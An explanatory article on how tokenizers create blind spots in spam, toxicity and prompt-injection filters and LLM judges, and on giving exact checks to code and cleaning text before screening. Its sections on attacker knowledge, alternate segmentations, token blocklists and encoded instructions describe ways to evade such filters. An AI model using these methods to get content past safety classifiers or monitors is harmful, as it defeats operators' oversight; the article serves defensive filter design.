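# Tokenization blind spots in text filters and monitors

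## How filters and language models turn text into tokens

In tokenization, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into chunks called tokens and replaces each one with a number. A token can be as long as a word or as short as a single byte. Language models compute only on these numbers, as do many of the systems that guard them, such as spam filters, toxicity classifiers and detectors of prompt injection (text written to make a model do something its operator does not want).

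Splitting text into tokens saves a great deal of computation, but the resulting numbers may leave out facts a person can check at a glance, such as how many letters a word has or whether it carries an accent. Two models with different tokenizers can also get quite different numbers from the same text, which matters when one model screens the input to another.

A filter is a rule or classifier that labels or blocks text. The target is the model or person that reads the text that the filter lets through. A judge is a language model asked to decide whether a text is acceptable, so it does a filter's job, and it also works on tokens. A blind spot is a difference in the text that matters to the target but that the filter's tokens hide or distort.

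### One sentence, from letters to a score

Hugging Face, a company that maintains a widely used open library of language models, teaches the process in *Behind the pipeline* with a small classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. A toxicity filter has the same parts but different labels. The example sentence is "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life."

Before the sentence is split, a normalizer rewrites its characters into a standard form, here by changing every capital letter to lowercase. The normalizer in Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, which belongs to a closely related model, also strips accents, so "Héllò hôw are ü?" becomes "hello how are u?". Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, can encode the same character in different ways, and many normalizers convert these encodings into a single form. Normalization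 is optional, and according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), the tokenizer for the Llama models does not normalize its input.

This tokenizer next splits the text roughly into words, cutting at spaces and punctuation. That leaves thirteen pieces, because "I've" becomes three, including the apostrophe, and the full stop is a separate piece. The tokenizer then looks up each piece in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. The vocabulary contains every piece except "huggingface", so the tokenizer cuts that one in two.

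That makes fourteen tokens, each with its own number. The token "course" is 2607, "life" is 2166, and "huggingface" is 17662 followed by 12172. Hugging Face's *Putting it all together* shows that the tokenizer also adds a marker at each end, numbers 101 and 102, because the model was trained with them. These markers are reserved tokens that carry structure and no content, and they bring the sentence to sixteen numbers.

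Each number picks out one row of a large table. This row, a list of values adjusted during training, is the token's embedding. According to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes in the token as this row. In the example each row has 768 values, so the network receives sixteen rows of 768 values rather than the letters themselves.

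The network's layers then combine the rows, and a last small layer reduces the result to two raw scores, −1.5607 for "negative" and 1.6123 for "positive". To get a probability, the program raises *e* to each score and divides by the sum:

e^1.6123 / (e^1.6123 + e^−1.5607) = 0.9598

So the classifier scores the sentence as 96% positive and "I hate this so much!" as 99.95% negative. An operator can turn such a classifier into a filter just by choosing a threshold and blocking whatever scores above it.

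Row 2607 of the embedding table represents "course" only because the model was trained with a vocabulary that gave "course" that number. An operator who wants a filter to split text differently therefore can't just swap the tokenizer, and usually has to change or retrain the classifier too. The operator can still clean the text before it reaches the tokenizer.

### Why models use pieces of words

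Splitting text into whole words or single characters is more obvious, but both methods have drawbacks. No list of whole words can be complete. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) started from translation models that had room for only 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle the rest. The 100 rare words they examined from their German training text included 56 compounds and 21 names, and most of the 100 could be translated from their parts if the model had those parts.

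Splitting text into single characters solves that problem, since any word can be spelled out. But a sentence of ten words becomes a sequence of fifty or sixty characters, which takes more computation and puts more distance between the parts of the text that a model has to connect. Each character also means very little, as Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* illustrates by comparing the letter "l" with the word "love".

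Subword tokenization falls between the two, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose tokenizer many researchers still use as an example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries: the 256 possible bytes, 50,000 longer chunks built from them, and one marker for the end of a text. Because computers store all text as bytes, this tokenizer can tokenize any text. A character outside the basic Latin alphabet often takes several bytes, so a token may hold only part of one, as Raschka points out in a guide to the method.

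A language model receives the six letters of "course" as one number, 2607, and nothing in that number shows that the word begins with c. A model can still learn a good deal of spelling indirectly during training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, to count a letter in words that its vocabulary holds as single tokens. It answered 66.5% of 1,001 questions correctly, and 73.5% when given the same text one character at a time. The model had learned much of the spelling of its tokens but had also missed a lot. Direct access to the letters fixed only some of the errors, as counting is hard for other reasons too.

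The Llama tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, the way people write thousands, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, with no change to the model or the text.

### Three ways to cut a word

Almost every current tokenizer uses one of three methods. Each learns its vocabulary once from a sample of text, then applies it unchanged to all later text. Hugging Face's course explains all three with a toy sample in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The word "hugs" is enough to show how the methods differ.

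**Byte-pair encoding (BPE)** began in 1994 as a way to compress files, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to words. Training starts from single letters, joins the most frequent neighbouring pair, then counts again and repeats. In the toy example in Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, u and g are the most frequent pair, appearing together 20 times, so the first rule joins them into "ug". The second rule joins u and n into "un", with a count of 16, and the third joins h and "ug" into "hug", with 15. The example stops after three rules, but a real tokenizer learns tens of thousands.

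Cutting a new word involves no counting. The tokenizer splits the word into letters and applies the learned rules in the order in which it learned them:

1. Start with h, u, g, s.
2. The rule for "ug" gives h, ug, s.
3. The rule for "un" finds nothing to join.
4. The rule for "hug" gives hug, s.

No remaining rule applies, so the result is hug + s. Since the rules and their order are fixed, the same text always gives the same numbers.

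BPE applies its merge rules in a fixed order, so it does not necessarily choose the longest piece available. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Thing" in GPT-2's tokenizer. The vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing", but the order of the rules produces "T" + "hing".

**WordPiece**, which Google developed and used for its BERT models, does take the longest piece. It keeps separate entries for chunks that start a word and chunks that continue one, and marks the latter with two hash signs, so ##s is an s inside or at the end of a word. Google never released the training code, and Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* calls its account of the training a best guess. In that account, WordPiece also joins pairs, but it scores each pair by dividing its count by the product of its parts' counts. In the toy sample, u and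 g score 20 / (36 × 20), or 0.028, while g and s score 5 / (20 × 5), or 0.05. The rarer pair scores higher because its parts seldom occur apart, so ##gs enters the vocabulary first, followed by "hu" and "hug".

The tokenizer keeps this vocabulary but not the order in which its entries were added. Given "hugs", it looks for the longest entry that matches the start of the word. The whole word is not in the vocabulary, but "hug" is, so it cuts there and repeats the search on the remainder, which gives hug + ##s. If it had replayed its joins in order, as BPE does, it would have joined g and s first and produced hu + ##gs, which shares no token IDs with hug + ##s.

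If WordPiece cannot match some part of a word, it turns the whole word into a single "unknown" token, according to the definition in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020). The toy vocabulary has no m, so "bum" becomes "unknown" even though the b and the u would match. BPE with the same letters would lose only the m, and BPE on bytes would lose nothing. One unfamiliar character can therefore remove an entire word from what a WordPiece filter receives.

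**Unigram** is a probability-based method that Kudo (2018) introduced for machine translation in *Subword Regularization*. Its training runs in the opposite direction from that of the other two methods. It starts with far too many candidate chunks, estimates how probable each one is, and repeatedly removes those whose loss least lowers the probability of the sample, perhaps a fifth of them per round. It always keeps single characters, so it can spell any word made of characters from the sample.

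To cut a word, the tokenizer gives each possible split a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(split) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

A Unigram tokenizer multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each possible split and takes the split with the highest product. Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* uses a toy vocabulary of fifteen chunks whose counts add up to 210. "hug" has a count of 15 and "s" a count of 5, so hug + s gets 15/210 × 5/210, or about 0.0017. The split h + ug + s gets only 0.00016. Splits with fewer tokens tend to get higher products because each extra token multiplies the result by another small number.

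The splits hu + gs and h + ugs also score 0.0017. They tie because the sample is so small that the counts coincide, so the tokenizer takes whichever split it finds first. Such ties are rare with real text. For the made-up word "unhug", the best split is un + hug, which scores 16/210 × 15/210, or 0.0054, while the next best, u + n + hug, scores 0.0009. A long word has too many splits to try one by one, so the tokenizer works from left to right and stores only the best split ending at each position.

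| | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept after training | joining rules in order, and the vocabulary | the vocabulary only | the vocabulary, with a probability for each token |
| "hugs" | hug + s | hug + ##s | hug + s (tied with two other splits) |
| "unhug" | un + hug | unknown | un + hug |
| Found in | GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, RoBERTa | BERT, DistilBERT | T5, XLNet, XLM-RoBERTa |

("unhug" fails in WordPiece because no word in the toy sample starts with u, so the vocabulary holds that letter only as a continuation.)

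The last row of the table is a rough guide, since versions within a model family can differ. Hugging Face's course lists DeBERTa, a family that many filters come from, under BPE, but the DeBERTa filters tested in *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) used Unigram. It is worth checking the tokenizer's configuration file, which specifies the method.

### One text, many possible cuts

A tokenizer produces one segmentation of a given text, called the canonical segmentation, but the vocabulary nearly always allows others. In GPT-2, the word "the" is token 1169. The tokens "th" and "e" (400 and 68) spell the same word, but the tokenizer never produces that pair for it. Vieira and colleagues give a way to test whether a list of token numbers is canonical, which is to turn it back into text, tokenize that text, and compare the two lists.

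The number of possible segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text. "Hello, world" already has hundreds. Kudo lists five for a similar greeting and notes that a translation model handles them as completely different inputs, because each reaches the model as a different list of numbers.

Language models mostly still work on non-canonical segmentations, even though they are normally trained only on canonical ones. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters on 20 benchmarks, using randomly chosen segmentations. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. The models with higher initial scores also lost less. A filter built on a capable model may therefore handle unusual segmentations, but a capable target model will handle them too, perhaps better than the filter does.

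Canonical segmentation also explains why a small edit can have a large effect. In GPT-2, "than" is token 14813 and "thanks" is token 27547, so adding two letters replaces the first token with an unrelated one. Texts that look almost identical to a person may share few tokens, and a classifier has to learn separately that they mean similar things.

### Three kinds of blind spot

*Facts inside a token* include spelling, word length, the number of times a letter occurs and the exact wording of a string. Suppose a company wants to stop messages that contain a product code with a wrong digit. A person can compare the codes character by character, but a classifier gets a few tokens, each covering several characters, and has to rely on whatever it has learned about their spelling. The results on letter counting suggest that this will often work but will fail too often to enforce an exact rule.

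The filter and the target model usually have separate tokenizers and often separate normalizers, so they can process the same text differently. For example, suppose "Hello, how are you?" has an accidental second space before "you". BERT's tokenizer drops the extra space and separates the comma from "Hello". GPT-2's keeps the extra space as a separate piece, while T5's drops it but leaves the comma attached to "Hello". Accents can create a wider gap. If a filter strips them, it processes "hello" while a Llama model behind it receives "héllò". The filter then can't detect the accents, even if they affect the target model's output.

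An edit is dangerous when it changes the filter's tokens a lot but barely affects the target's understanding of the text. Schulz and colleagues made small changes to texts and tested them on nine filters for spam, toxicity and prompt injection. Some of the filters then missed texts that they had caught before, although a language model or an email recipient could still understand them. How often this happened depended heavily on the tokenization method. If a filter used the target's tokenizer, both models would receive the same tokens, but a small classifier would still not understand an unusual spelling as well as a large model does, because the two have learned different things about those tokens.

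*Badly learned tokens.* An embedding gets its values from training, so a token that rarely or never appears in the training text keeps values that mean little. Sennrich and colleagues noticed a harmless case in 2015. Their tokenizer had built the chunk "safeguar" on the way to "safeguard", and then every "safeguar" in the training text became part of the longer word. The shorter chunk stayed in the vocabulary, but the model had no examples to learn it from. They found no such chunks when they tested their system, and suggested undoing the last joins if one appeared. In large language models, some poorly trained tokens cause plainly abnormal behaviour, and researchers call these glitch tokens.

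The distinction matters in practice because fixing one kind of blind spot can leave the others in place. A filter with a better tokenization method still cannot count letters reliably, and a filter that uses the target's tokenizer may share the target's badly learned tokens.

### What an attacker controls and knows

Any measure of how easily an attacker can evade a filter depends on what the attacker can control. Most public services accept text and tokenize it themselves, so an attacker can choose the characters but not how they are split into tokens. Every segmentation that reaches the filter or the target is therefore canonical. Schulz and colleagues ran their experiments under these conditions.

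Some interfaces accept token numbers directly, as does any open model that people run on their own computers. An attacker with this access can choose how the text is split into tokens, as well as the text itself. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into p + enguin, but its vocabulary also allows peng + uin. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) shows that changing only the segmentation can weaken a model's safety training. A filter that inspects only the text can't detect this change, because the text stays the same.

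An attacker who learns only whether a message was blocked gets one bit per attempt. If the attacker also sees the score, they can tell that an edit lowered it from 0.96 to 0.80, which is useful even if the filter still blocks the message. Schulz and colleagues assume the attacker can see the score, so their results are weaker evidence about attackers who can only observe which messages get through.

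An operator can keep scores private and refuse token numbers, but the tokenizer is harder to hide. Schulz and colleagues point out that it usually comes with the model family, so an attacker who correctly guesses the family probably also knows how the filter splits text. If the filter is a publicly downloadable model, an attacker can run a copy and read every score, whatever the live service returns.

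## Which checks to give to code: counting, spelling and exact matching

Some questions about a message have exactly one right answer, such as whether it exceeds 500 characters or contains the order number 40718. Ordinary code answers these questions correctly every time because it works on the characters themselves. A classifier or a judge works on tokens and has to infer the characters, so it will sometimes be wrong. How often depends on the question, the model, and how much the model can write before it answers.

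### How often models miscount

Letter counting became the standard example after many chatbots said that "strawberry" has two r's. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to count the r's in 7,790 English words, chosen at random but with an even spread of word lengths. It got 1,188 wrong, or 15.25%. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small, separate list of words with the correct number of r's. Errors on the original words fell to 57, or 0.74%.

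The training carried over unevenly to other letters. After the model practised on r, its error rate for m dropped from 11.77% to 1.60%, but its error rate for a stayed near 13%. Conde and colleagues suspect that the model learned how many r's each token contains. The improvement on m suggests that it also learned something more general, though evidently not a method that works for every letter. An operator who fine-tunes a filter on one spelling rule would have to test every other rule separately. The 0.74% rate is also for random words, and someone trying to get past a filter can search for words on which it fails.

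Counting one letter is among the easier questions of this kind. For *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a general text collection and used them for four tasks. Seven models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
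| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence, counting from 0 | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence, counting from 0 | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

GPT-4o did best on every task. Mistral 7B, the smallest of the open models, found the last occurrence only 15.9% of the time. Rules about positions, such as "the third character of a product code must be a letter", therefore suit a model even less than rules about counts.

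Uzan and Pinter also checked whether different models fail on the same questions. The models mostly failed on different questions when counting a letter, so a second model would expose many of the first one's mistakes. Most of the models shared a large part of their errors when finding a letter's last occurrence, so a second model would help less there.

### Spelling the word out first

Models that miscount letters can often spell correctly. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters to spell single tokens from their own vocabularies, each at least five letters long, one letter at a time. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, while Amber, the weakest, spelled 58.9%. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later letters. The study excluded models of about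 three billion parameters because they spelled too poorly in early trials, and many filters are smaller than that.

To find where the spelling comes from, Hiraoka and Inui trained a small separate classifier to predict each letter of a token from its embedding alone. If the classifier succeeds, the embedding must contain the letter in some form. For three of the models, it predicted the first letter correctly more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. For Amber, it did much worse even on the first letter.

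They then repeated the test on the output of each layer while the model was spelling. Accuracy rose sharply partway through the network. In Llama 3, this happened a little before the halfway point, and by the last layers the classifier could predict almost every letter. So the model reconstructs most of the spelling before writing the next letter, rather than simply looking it up in the embedding table. A toxicity filter isn't asked to spell anything, and its training may give it little reason to reconstruct spellings.

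Once a model has spelled a word out letter by letter, each letter is usually a separate token, and later steps can count or compare those tokens directly. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do this often. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares nine models on 1,700 items from ten practical tasks, such as masking private numbers and reading maps drawn with text characters. The tasks need only simple logic, so most errors should come from misreading the characters.

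The masking task resembles what many filters do. A model had to find phone, card and identity numbers in a message and hide some of the digits, for example keeping only the first three and last four digits of a phone number. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long reasoning trace, produced exactly the right output for 54% of items, and GPT-4 for 59%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, reached 96%, and GPT-5 reached 98%.

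Hou and colleagues also scored whether the models had masked each sensitive number at all, even incorrectly. On that measure, V3 and GPT-4 already scored 0.93 and 0.92 out of 1. They mostly recognized the private numbers but made mistakes when editing the digits. This suggests using a model to identify the number and code to replace the digits.

R1 needed many more tokens to achieve its extra accuracy. It used about 3,200 per masking item where V3 used about 240, and a hundred times as many as V3 on a task about replaying keystrokes. The most direct evidence that the written steps matter comes from o4-mini, because Hou and colleagues ran the same model at two levels of effort. On finding diagonal lines of five stones on a board drawn in characters, it scored 42% at low effort and 97% at high effort, with about six times as many tokens overall. An operator who lowers the reasoning effort to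 save money may also lose the model's ability to read characters.

More reasoning did not help every model. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model masked none of the items correctly. On a task about copying biological sequences by rule, the same model's score peaked at around 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then fell. When GPT-5 encoded and decoded simple ciphers, its output was on average 96% similar to the right answer but exactly right only 40% of the time. That similarity would be excellent for a summary, but it isn't enough for identifiers, because changing one character produces a different identifier.

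Hou and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict how often each character occurs in a string, using the internal values of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, at the string's last token. The classifiers did far better than chance within the first two or three layers. They did best on ordinary words and special symbols, worse on misspelt words and worst on random letters. Serial numbers and access codes look a lot like random letters, so a model may represent least well the strings that most need exact checking.

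### Where current models stand

The newest model in these studies is GPT-5, released in August 2025, and several stronger generations have followed. In November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that small variations, such as misspelling the word with an extra r, could still make them answer incorrectly. Such failures were not hard to find, but the examples were selected from a few attempts, so they give no error rate. They do suggest that the models had learned the answer to the famous question better than they had learned to count letters.

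The best recent evidence on easy questions in general comes from Google's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). It has 544 questions that people find simple, arranged in families of four close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which gives credit for a family only if a model answers all four variants correctly four times each.

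*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the exam allowed no web search and no code. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right and all sixteen answers right in 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have gotten all sixteen right in only about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). The errors must therefore cluster in a few families. Asking the same question again does little against such errors, and an attacker who finds a question the model gets wrong can keep using it.

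None of these scores measures how often models count letters correctly. One published question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, but the sign is in an image. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much more on text than on images. A leading model with time to reason very likely counts the letters of an ordinary word correctly almost every time. If it has a code tool, it can also write a one-line program to count them.

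A filter usually runs on every message, so operators choose small models and short answers. Models read characters worst under these conditions.

### What causes the errors

Conde and colleagues attribute the miscounting to tokens, since a model that never receives letters has trouble counting them. Uzan and Pinter tested this. For each question, they recorded the number of tokens in the word, the word's length and the correct answer, then calculated how strongly each correlated with the model's accuracy. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship, with accuracy falling as the other quantity rises.

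GPT-4o's accuracy at counting letters had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (0.009) and a modest negative correlation with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.340). Words that contained the letter many times were harder, regardless of how the tokenizer split them. Six of the seven models showed this pattern, and Llama 3.3 70B was the exception. The number of occurrences accounts for about 12% of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy, so most of the variation is unexplained.

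The result was different for letter positions. GPT-4o's failures were most closely tied to the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of −0.245 for the first occurrence and −0.259 for the last. The order of letters seems harder to recover from a long token than from a short one.

The near-zero figure for counting doesn't show how well the same models would count if they had received letters from the start. All seven use BPE, so the comparison is between words cut into few tokens and words cut into many. Rabe and colleagues came closer to testing this by training pairs of small models on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair had ordinary embeddings, while the other had each token's embedding mixed with values for the first 16 bytes of its spelling, so it received the letters without any change to the segmentation.

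Adding the spelling raised the letter-counting accuracy of a model with about 900 million parameters from 12.6% to 27.4%. Its accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version, with or without the spelling, could reverse any words. Missing letters were therefore part of the problem, but the model still got most counts wrong when it had them.

In a control experiment, Rabe and colleagues gave every token the spelling of another, randomly chosen token. The model's general prediction error still fell by most of the same amount, from 2.912 to 2.901, compared with 2.897 with the right spellings. So part of the general benefit has nothing to do with spelling. Wrong spellings seem less likely to help with counting, but the researchers reported no such control for it. They trained their models from scratch, and nobody knows yet whether an operator could add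 the method to an existing filter.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, offers a way to state what such experiments prove. Change one stage of the process, leave the rest alone, and subtract the new error rate from the old one:

Δ = error rate before − error rate after

Zheng and colleagues' letter-counting test changed the segmentation but not the text, and Δ was 7 percentage points. A positive Δ shows that the change helps, but as Boman stresses, it does not show that the stage was the only cause of the errors. In this test, more than three quarters of the errors remained after every letter had its own token, and some of those may come from the unfamiliar segmentation.

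Since models miscount even when they receive the letters, a different tokenizer won't turn one into a dependable counter.

### Exact counting is possible in principle

It would be wrong to conclude that tokens make exact counting impossible. Boman gives a short proof of the opposite. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into str + aw + berry. Every r in the word lies in exactly one of those tokens, so the counts add up:

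r's in "strawberry" = r's in "str" + r's in "aw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

The same holds for any text and any basic Latin character. A vocabulary is a finite list, so a table could store how many times each letter occurs in each token. For Llama 3, with 128,256 tokens and 26 letters, the table would hold about 3.3 million small numbers. A model that had learned this table and could add would count letters perfectly from tokens alone.

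A letter's position can be found in a similar way. In "strawberry", the two tokens before "berry" have 3 and 2 letters, and three letters of "berry" come before the last r. Counting from 0, the last r is therefore at position 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. Finding a position takes more stored information than counting does, because it requires the order of the letters inside the token and the length of every token before it. That may be why models are worse at finding positions than at counting.

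The proof covers basic Latin characters because each one is a single byte. The bytes of an é can end up in two different tokens. Neither token then contains an é, so the sum of the per-token counts leaves it out. The sum also describes the text that the tokens spell, which is not always the text that someone sent. If a normalizer has removed the accents, the sum won't include the original accented characters.

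More importantly, the proof doesn't show what any real model has learned. A trained model may have gaps in its table, add unreliably or use a rough shortcut that works for common words. Boman reports no experiments and explicitly distinguishes information that is present in the tokens from information that a model can use. The measured error rates are evidence about what models can use. A program can count the characters of the original text directly, without a table.

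### Three ways to look for a string

Many filters have to check for particular strings, such as the name of an unannounced product or a leaked password. An operator can search the characters, search the token numbers or ask a model whether the string is there. Searching the token numbers finds a particular sequence of tokens rather than a particular string, so it isn't just a more efficient way to search the characters.

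A small made-up vocabulary shows why. It uses BPE and has nine tokens, where ␣ stands for a space:

1 = ␣, 2 = g, 3 = h, 4 = s, 5 = u, 6 = ug, 7 = hug, 8 = hugs, 9 = ␣hug

The tokenizer learned the joins in order, from token 6 to token 9. An operator who wants to block the string "hug" might put token 7 on a blocklist.

| Text | Tokens | Numbers | Contains "hug"? | Contains token 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
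| hug | hug | 7 | yes | yes |
| hugs | hugs | 8 | yes | no |
| hugs hug | hugs + ␣hug | 8, 9 | yes | no |
| hug, sent as token numbers | h + ug | 3, 6 | yes | no |
| ugh | ug + h | 6, 3 | no | no |

The blocklist catches only the first row. It misses the second because the string is part of a longer token, and the third because the word follows a space and so gets a different token. The tokenizer can't produce the fourth row, but a user who is allowed to send token IDs can, and so can a language model that writes its answer one token at a time.

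Adding more numbers to the list doesn't really solve this. If the operator also blocks tokens 3 and 6, the filter stops "ugh", which doesn't contain "hug". Blocking the exact sequence 3, 6 avoids that mistake but still misses h + u + g. A longer string can be split into tokens in far more ways.

Real vocabularies have the same problem on a larger scale. Rabe and colleagues found eleven tokens for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, with differences such as capital letters and leading spaces. They also listed sixteen ways "strawberry" can appear, with various capitals and punctuation marks in front, and the tokenizer used 22 different tokens across them. Token numbers are also specific to one vocabulary, so if the operator changes to a model with another tokenizer, number 7 will stand for something else and the old list will block the wrong text without any error message.

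Operators often encounter token blocklists as an output control that sets the probability of chosen tokens to zero so that a model never writes them. With token 7 forbidden, the model in the example can still spell "hug" by writing h and then ug. The dependable method is to turn the tokens back into text and search the characters. When text arrives in pieces, a string can begin in one piece and finish in the next, so the code has to keep the end of the previous piece, which for "hug" means the last two characters. Blocking by token number is right only when the number itself has the effect, as with reserved tokens.

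A character search has limits too. A plain search for "hug" also finds "huge" but misses "Hug", so the operator must decide whether the string has to stand alone as a word and whether capitals matter. The search also misses "h-u-g", or "hug" with a lookalike character in place of a letter, unless the code cleans the text first. But the operator can write these decisions down and test them, and the search will then apply them to every message.

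Asking a model "Does this text contain the string 'hug'?" gives no such guarantee. In a similar task from Hou and colleagues' benchmark, a model gets two small pictures made of characters and must list every position where they differ. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and invented differences, GPT-4 scored 0.04 and DeepSeek-V3 0.07. GPT-5 scored 0.98, using about 6,600 tokens per item. A program compares the same pictures in one step per character and makes no mistakes.

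A model can recognize what a string search can't, such as a message that describes an unannounced product without naming it. It may also accept a near match, such as a name with a letter missing. That is an error under an exact rule, but it is useful if the operator wants to know whether people are discussing the product.

### Dividing the work

As a rule of thumb, code should do a check if someone could write down in advance how to get the right answer for any possible text. If the answer depends on what the writer meant, a model should do it.

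Checksums are a clear case for code. A checksum is an extra digit, calculated from the others, that lets a program detect a mistyped number. In a simple scheme, it is the last digit of the others' sum. The digits of 471 add up to 12, so the full number is 4712. A program would reject 4812 because 4 + 8 + 1 is 13, so the last digit should be 3. Llama's tokenizer splits 4712 into 471 and 2. To check the number, a model would have to recall the digits inside the first token, add them and compare the last digit of the sum with the second token. A program can do this in one line of code. Passing a checksum does not prove that a number was issued, so code should also look it up in a list of issued numbers where one exists.

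Many rules have one part suited to code and another suited to a model. For example, a company may want to block private details about an employee called Rose Field. Code can find every message containing that name, and a model can then decide which are about the employee and which are about a field of roses. The operator can also put the search result in the model's prompt so that the model doesn't have to find the name itself. The model should still receive some messages in which the search found nothing, since people can describe someone without using a name.

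| Check | Who should do it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Code | Count characters. If the limit protects the target's capacity, run the target's tokenizer and count its tokens. |
| Number of times a letter, digit or symbol occurs | Code | Count in the original text, before a normalizer changes it. |
| Exact names | Code, then a model | Code searches the cleaned text, and a model judges who or what the name refers to. |
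| Identifiers, such as order numbers and product codes | Code | Check the format character by character, then look the identifier up in a list. |
| Checksums | Code | Recalculate the extra digit and compare. |
| Masking private numbers | Code, with help from a model | Code finds the standard formats and replaces the digits. A model can point out numbers that only the context marks as private. |
| Descriptions and loose references | A model | Ask about the subject of the message and not about a string. |
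| Meaning, such as threats, insults or attempts to manipulate another model | A model | Use a classifier or a judge, and give it the results of the code checks where they help. |

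## Cleaning and splitting text before it is tokenized

Code can also repair a text before a classifier or a judge reads it. Someone who wants to disrupt a filter's tokenization might put a Cyrillic letter or an invisible character inside an English word. A program can find and reverse many of these changes.

### Five steps in order

The usual steps are to decode the text, normalize its Unicode characters, remove or flag invisible characters, replace look-alike letters and tidy the spacing. The table shows one message going through all five steps. In it, ␣ is an ordinary space, · is a zero-width space (which takes up no room on the screen), and the "о" in "fоr" is Cyrillic.

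| Step | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| As received | ｇｒｅｅｎ%20t·ea␣␣fоr␣② |
| Decode | ｇｒｅｅｎ␣t·ea␣␣fоr␣② |
| Normalize | green␣t·ea␣␣fоr␣2 |
| Remove invisible characters | green␣tea␣␣fоr␣2 |
| Replace look-alikes | green␣tea␣␣for␣2 |
| Tidy the spacing | green␣tea␣for␣2 |

**Decoding** comes first because the later steps work on characters, and encoded text hides them. For example, a space in a web address becomes %20, which a tokenizer treats as a percent sign and two digits. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner, which had no decoding step, caught instructions containing look-alike letters, zero-width characters, full-width letters and HTML character codes. It missed instructions in URL encoding (the %20 kind) and in Base64, which represents any data using 64 plain characters.

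One round of decoding may not be enough, since %2520 decodes to %20, which must be decoded again to produce a space. The paper recommends decoding until nothing changes and scanning again after every round, but it did not test nested encodings. An operator would also need to limit the number of rounds and the size of the result, because a small message could otherwise expand into a very large one.

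Decoding can spoil a text about encoding. For example, "%20 means a space" loses its first word. Base64 is harder because nothing marks it as Base64. The English word "life" is valid Base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes. It is safer to decode suspected Base64 into a separate copy for the filter, keep that copy only if it contains readable text, and leave the original message unchanged.

**Unicode normalization** has four standard forms, and two matter most here. NFC gives each character one encoding, so é comes out the same whether it was stored as one character or as an e followed by an accent. NFKC does the same and also replaces characters that Unicode classifies as variants of simpler ones. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), these include full-width and circled characters, joined letters such as ﬁ, superscripts, fractions and the no-break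 space.

NFKC never changes text that consists only of ASCII characters (the basic Latin letters, digits and common punctuation marks), so it leaves "h-u-g", "h u g" and a zero in place of an o as they are. It also leaves the Cyrillic а alone, because Unicode treats it as a separate letter rather than a variant of the Latin a. It doesn't remove zero-width spaces either.

NFKC can change the meaning of text. For example, it turns 10² into 102 and 5½ into 51⁄2. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", and its FAQ page, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers and loose matching. By that advice, NFKC suits a copy that only the filter reads, while the text sent to the target should normally get NFC.

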